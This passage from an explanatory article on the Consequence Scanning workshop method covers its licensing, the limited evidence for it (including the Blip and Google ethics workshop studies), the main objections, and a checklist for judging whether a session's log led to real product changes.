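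Sam Brown co-founded Consequential, a community interest company (a British form of business that must serve a public benefit), to help investors and technology companies innovate responsibly. At Consequential, she taught the method to people working on online safety. *How to build responsibility into product development*, from the British innovation network KTN, advertised the session. The method dates from Brown's time at Doteveryone, although KTN wrote that she had pioneered it at Consequential.

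Brown has encouraged others to change the method. Her *Responsible innovation*, an article for the consultancy Public Digital, says that teams can design sessions to fit their own values. The ODI is the official steward, but there is no single current edition. A team that wants a workshop can still use Doteveryone's manual, and one that needs a formal risk document may prefer CARE.

### What the licence allows

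Doteveryone released the kit under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public permission to reuse copyrighted work. This one, known as CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, has three main conditions:

- **Attribution:** anyone who shares the material must credit the source, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything.
- **Non-commercial:** the use must not be mainly for commercial advantage or payment.
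- **Share-alike:** anyone who publishes an adaptation must do so under the same or a compatible licence.

Copyright protects the wording and design of the manual and cards, but not the idea of asking a team three questions and sorting the answers, so a company can run sessions on its own products without permission. It's less clear whether the company can also print the kit for those sessions without permission, because it hopes to make money from the products. But Doteveryone clearly intended companies to use the kit, and an objection seems unlikely.

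A charity can translate the cards or add examples and publish the result free of charge, as long as it gives credit and uses the same licence. A consultant who charges for workshops can teach the method with newly written materials, but needs separate permission to use Doteveryone's materials in that business.

Salesforce's toolkit credits Doteveryone and links to the manual, but its text doesn't mention a licence. Whether share-alike applies depends on how much of the original wording and design Salesforce reused, and on whether it had a separate agreement. Anyone who wants to adapt Build with Intention should ask Salesforce about the terms first.

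The ODI released CARE's code under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use of the software but doesn't cover Doteveryone's manual or cards. When the two organisations announced the handover in 2020, they said the ODI was taking on the resources but didn't mention who would own the copyright. A consultancy that wants to sell training with the original cards should first ask the ODI whether it can grant permission.

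## What evidence there is, and how sessions fail

No study appears to have tested Consequence Scanning against another method, or followed a log to see whether the product changed. A small study would be easy to miss, though, because research on workshops inside companies is scattered. The direct evidence comes mostly from people who ran or attended sessions and liked them. Research on similar methods gives somewhat better reasons to expect a benefit, and shows in fair detail how sessions go wrong.

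### Reports from people who have used it

The weakest evidence is the praise that Doteveryone published in a post three months after the launch. George Unsworth, chief executive of Mortar and a fellow of the Finance Innovation Lab, wrote that considering unintended consequences had helped his team spot future problems, deliver better services and work together better. He gave no example of a service that changed, and Doteveryone was using the quotation to promote its kit. Doteveryone also wrote in the post that everyone who practises the method is "taking immediate and practical steps", which it can't have known.

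Doteveryone also quoted one anonymous reply to its feedback survey, from someone who could "definitely see how it would engage team members". That is a prediction rather than a report of what a team did. Doteveryone didn't say how many people replied or how many were disappointed.

Accounts by practitioners are stronger evidence, because the writers weren't selling the method and mentioned its faults. The software tester behind the blog QA Hiccupps joined a session in which participants played the team preparing to launch Facebook Portal, a video-calling device. The tester would happily run a session at work, and thought the method went further than an ordinary risk assessment because it covers good effects and can expose harms that a team intends. But the session was in 2022, when Portal had been on sale for years, so the participants had hindsight. The tester also remarked that making time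 to stop and think is useful with or without much structure. If so, some of the benefit people report may come from the hour set aside to think rather than from the method's three questions.

The GOV.UK Forms team used the method on a real service and produced action tickets, the most concrete result in any of these accounts. A ticket is good evidence that a concern became part of the team's planned work. To credit the workshop with an improvement, we would also need to know that someone finished the ticket and that the team wouldn't have written it without the workshop.

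The World Economic Forum's case study of Salesforce has the largest numbers. Over two years, 4,900 employees attended the ethics session of a boot camp for new staff in technology, marketing and product roles. More than 14,000 received the ethics team's newsletter. Salesforce clearly put effort into spreading the idea, but these figures don't show how many people attended a Build with Intention workshop or how many products changed as a result. The case study does describe one large-scale change, the replacement of thousands of instances of outdated language, such as some technical uses of "master", but that came from a separate project with employee groups.

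At least one academic study has evaluated Consequence Scanning. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on 27 tools. It lists an evaluation of Consequence Scanning in *From Ethical Artificial Intelligence Principles to Practice* (Crockett, Brophy and colleagues, 2022), which used a workshop and a follow-up survey.

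Berman and colleagues distinguish a tool's usability (how easily people can use it) from its effectiveness (whether using it produces the intended result). Most of the publications dealt with usability. Only four discussed effectiveness directly, and the evaluation of Consequence Scanning wasn't one of them. A survey after a workshop can show that people found it clear and worthwhile, but it comes too early to show what happened to the product.

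A better test wouldn't be very hard to design. A company with many product teams could give half of them a Consequence Scanning session and the other half an hour to discuss consequences however they liked. Six months later, someone who didn't know which teams had done which could count the concerns that had led to changes. Berman and colleagues point to education, where researchers routinely make such comparisons even though pupils move between classes and schools change their policies halfway through.

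### Research on similar methods

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American institutions. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but rarely did so. The main barriers were the lack of a formal process and an academic culture that rewards fast progress and publication.

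Doteveryone also found the first barrier in agile teams, so the interviews support its decision to offer a set time and procedure. Product teams face their own version of the second barrier in release dates and sales targets. The 20 interviewees were academics rather than members of product teams, although all had some experience of industry.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether examples of past harms help people think of more. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024), in *BLIP*, built a website that used GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, to extract harms from technology journalism and summarise them. Nine computer scientists who specialised in social media, voice assistants or virtual reality listed harmful consequences in their field. They first worked from memory, then searched online, and finally browsed Blip, adding only new consequences each time. These are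 the averages per person:

| Source of ideas | New consequences | Areas of life covered (out of 10) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.1 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| Online search | 3.9 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Blip | 7.0 | 5.0 | 10.5 |

Everyone followed the same order, so participants had already listed the obvious answers by the time they used Blip. But they also spent the most time on Blip, and picking a harm from a catalogue is easier than thinking of one. The change in the range of harms is probably more informative than the count. Most participants began with harms close to their own research. One who had published on mental health and social media listed only health harms until Blip prompted them to consider privacy, the economy and freedom of speech.

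This supports the use of Doteveryone's prompt cards, especially the news stories on the 2019 cards. But the participants worked alone, and people in a mixed group might get some of the same range of ideas from one another. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, since the team still has to choose what to act on.

In a second study, six doctoral students used Blip on their own projects. They each found an average of 7.7 relevant articles in about 13 minutes. All six thought Blip would be useful to others in their area, but only four thought it useful for their own project. Three said they would use it for future projects, and three were neutral. One student building heart monitors learned a lot about social effects but wasn't sure it was their job to think about them. Examples can show people more effects without making them feel responsible for them, so a team that uses better prompts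 still needs to assign owners.

The largest and newest body of experience is reported in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 70 ethics workshops that Google ran for about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025. Each workshop lasted a day or two. The participating team worked through a story about its technology in the future, with members playing users, regulators or people out to misuse it, and then wrote down the actions it would take.

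The most relevant finding for Consequence Scanning is that teams showed signs of continuing to pay attention to those commitments in later discussions when they had put them into their formal goals or the product's requirements. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little visible effect afterwards. This supports sending consequences to the backlog. Telling colleagues about them may also help. One team shelved its commitments after a reorganisation, but a presentation and an internal website it had made at the facilitators' suggestion kept the conversation going.

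Lange and colleagues call their findings hypotheses. They didn't formally measure outcomes, the teams had volunteered, and all the authors have worked at Google. The trained facilitators also had far more time than a one-hour session with a printed sheet allows. The failures they describe therefore probably apply to Consequence Scanning more than the successes do, since ordinary teams are likely to run into problems that willing teams had even with expert help.

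### The main objections

A team that judges its own product has reasons to go easy on it. Even in good faith, people who like working together may avoid disagreement, and Lange and colleagues found that such teams sometimes had shallower discussions. But the people building a product know it better than any outside reviewer, and can change it next week. Inviting someone with no stake in the release, and letting a person outside the team read the log, would remove some of the bias with little effort. For a product that could seriously injure people, I wouldn't rely on those steps alone, and the company should also get an independent review.

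Participants also can't list consequences that none of them can imagine, and what they can imagine depends on their knowledge and backgrounds. Pang and colleagues make this point about workshop methods in general, including Future Ripples (2022), in which a group brainstorms about the impact of an innovation. A short list of harms therefore isn't evidence that a product is safe. No method avoids this problem entirely, and a team that holds no session won't imagine more. Teams can reduce the problem by bringing in outside material, such as past cases and complaints, and by holding another session once people are using the product.

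Doteveryone's original structure has no step for scoring severity or likelihood. This matters most for rare disasters, which a group can easily outvote. Leaving scores out is defensible because a team has little basis for putting a number on something that has never happened, and could spend the hour arguing over whether it is a three or a four. Teams that want a full risk register can use the Open Data Institute's CARE tool. A quicker remedy is to ask the questions that, according to the World Economic Forum, Salesforce's ethics team uses to set priorities: how much harm could occur, how soon, to whom, and what can anyone do about it?

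A more serious problem is that a session has no power to stop a release. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that many treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, and few gave guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation. The first criticism hardly applies to Consequence Scanning, a group discussion that includes sales and customer service, but the second does. The "influence" category allows for decisions that someone else may have to make, but the method gives an engineer no further recourse if a director says no.

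Giving the session a veto might make it worse, though. In the Google workshops, some participants became defensive and asked, "Are you going to block us for saying this?" People are probably more honest about a product's faults when admitting them can't delay the release. It seems better not to give the session a veto, and to have a named manager read the log before the release and sign the decision. The manager could still ignore a warning, but there would be a record that they had seen it.

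A team can also use the "monitor" category for any problem it would rather not face. Do and colleagues cite a related complaint, that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss foreseeable harms as too difficult or out of scope. Lange and colleagues recorded participants passing responsibility to others with remarks such as "that's a policy decision". Still, some things are outside a team's control, and without this category a session could get stuck on them. The remedy is to write down what would move the consequence out of "monitor", because a team that can't name anything that would make it act isn't monitoring the problem. In the parking app, for example, ten complaints a month about cars moving to the next district could oblige the product manager to raise the matter with the head of parking.

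Berman and colleagues observe that designers of responsible AI tools try to fit them into existing routines, but that some tools may work only if the routines change. This raises a basic doubt about Doteveryone's design, because an hour-long session that fits easily into a team's schedule is also easy to drop. At Google, teams under pressure tended to postpone taking part just when it mattered most. But a method that requires a new way of working may not be used at all, and according to Pang and colleagues, none of the 20 computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed was actively using the existing tools. Doteveryone was probably right to start with something easy. A company that takes the method seriously can then change its routine by requiring a session before any major release.

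### How to recognise a failed session

It can be a sign that a session is failing when a manager speaks first and everyone else agrees, or when the group settles on its answers within minutes. Quiet writing helps only if everyone respects it. In one Google workshop, a senior manager posted his thoughts in the shared chat during individual reflection, and the junior staff deferred to him. The facilitators collected written answers before the next discussion and invited junior members by name to speak. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were challenging his earlier points. Groups of 20 or more also tended to make more superficial commitments than groups of the recommended 8 to 16.

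Other signs appear in the log. Entries may be too vague to act on, such as "privacy". The more specific "photos show passers-by" led the parking team to blur faces. The owner column may be empty or list only "the team", which in practice often means nobody. Sometimes only the harms that are easy to fix have owners, and everything that might delay the release is under "monitor".

The last signs of a failed session take a few weeks to appear. Nothing from the log is in the backlog, or the items are there but drop further down at every planning meeting. Nobody has opened the log since the session. This can happen even after an excellent discussion, so participants' enthusiasm at the end of the hour is a poor guide to whether the session worked.

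### A test for a log

Someone who wasn't at the session can check a log in about 15 minutes, ideally two or three months later. The following test is a rule of thumb that nobody has validated:

1. Choose the three harms in the log that look most serious, ignoring the votes. Could a stranger tell what would happen, and to whom?
2. Does each of the three have a named owner and a next step, even if it is under "monitor"?
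3. Can the team show where each next step went, and say whether someone has finished it, is working on it or has dropped it?
4. Does the log include a harm to people who don't use the product, and one that follows from something the organisation wants?
5. Has the team updated the log since the session, and is there a date for the next review?
6. What is different about the product because of the session?

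The last question matters most. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer if the team considered a change and wrote down why it rejected it. If the team can't answer questions 3 and 6, the session probably produced little more than a record of a conversation. It's best to ask to see the backlog items themselves, because a tidy log is easy to write at the last minute.

The parking team's log looks fairly good on the day it is written. Its entries are specific, and they cover passers-by as well as users and include the extra fines the council wants. But the entry about private parking firms paying people for photos got no votes and has no owner. An outsider might well rank it among the three most serious harms, since the payments would give strangers a reason to follow drivers around.
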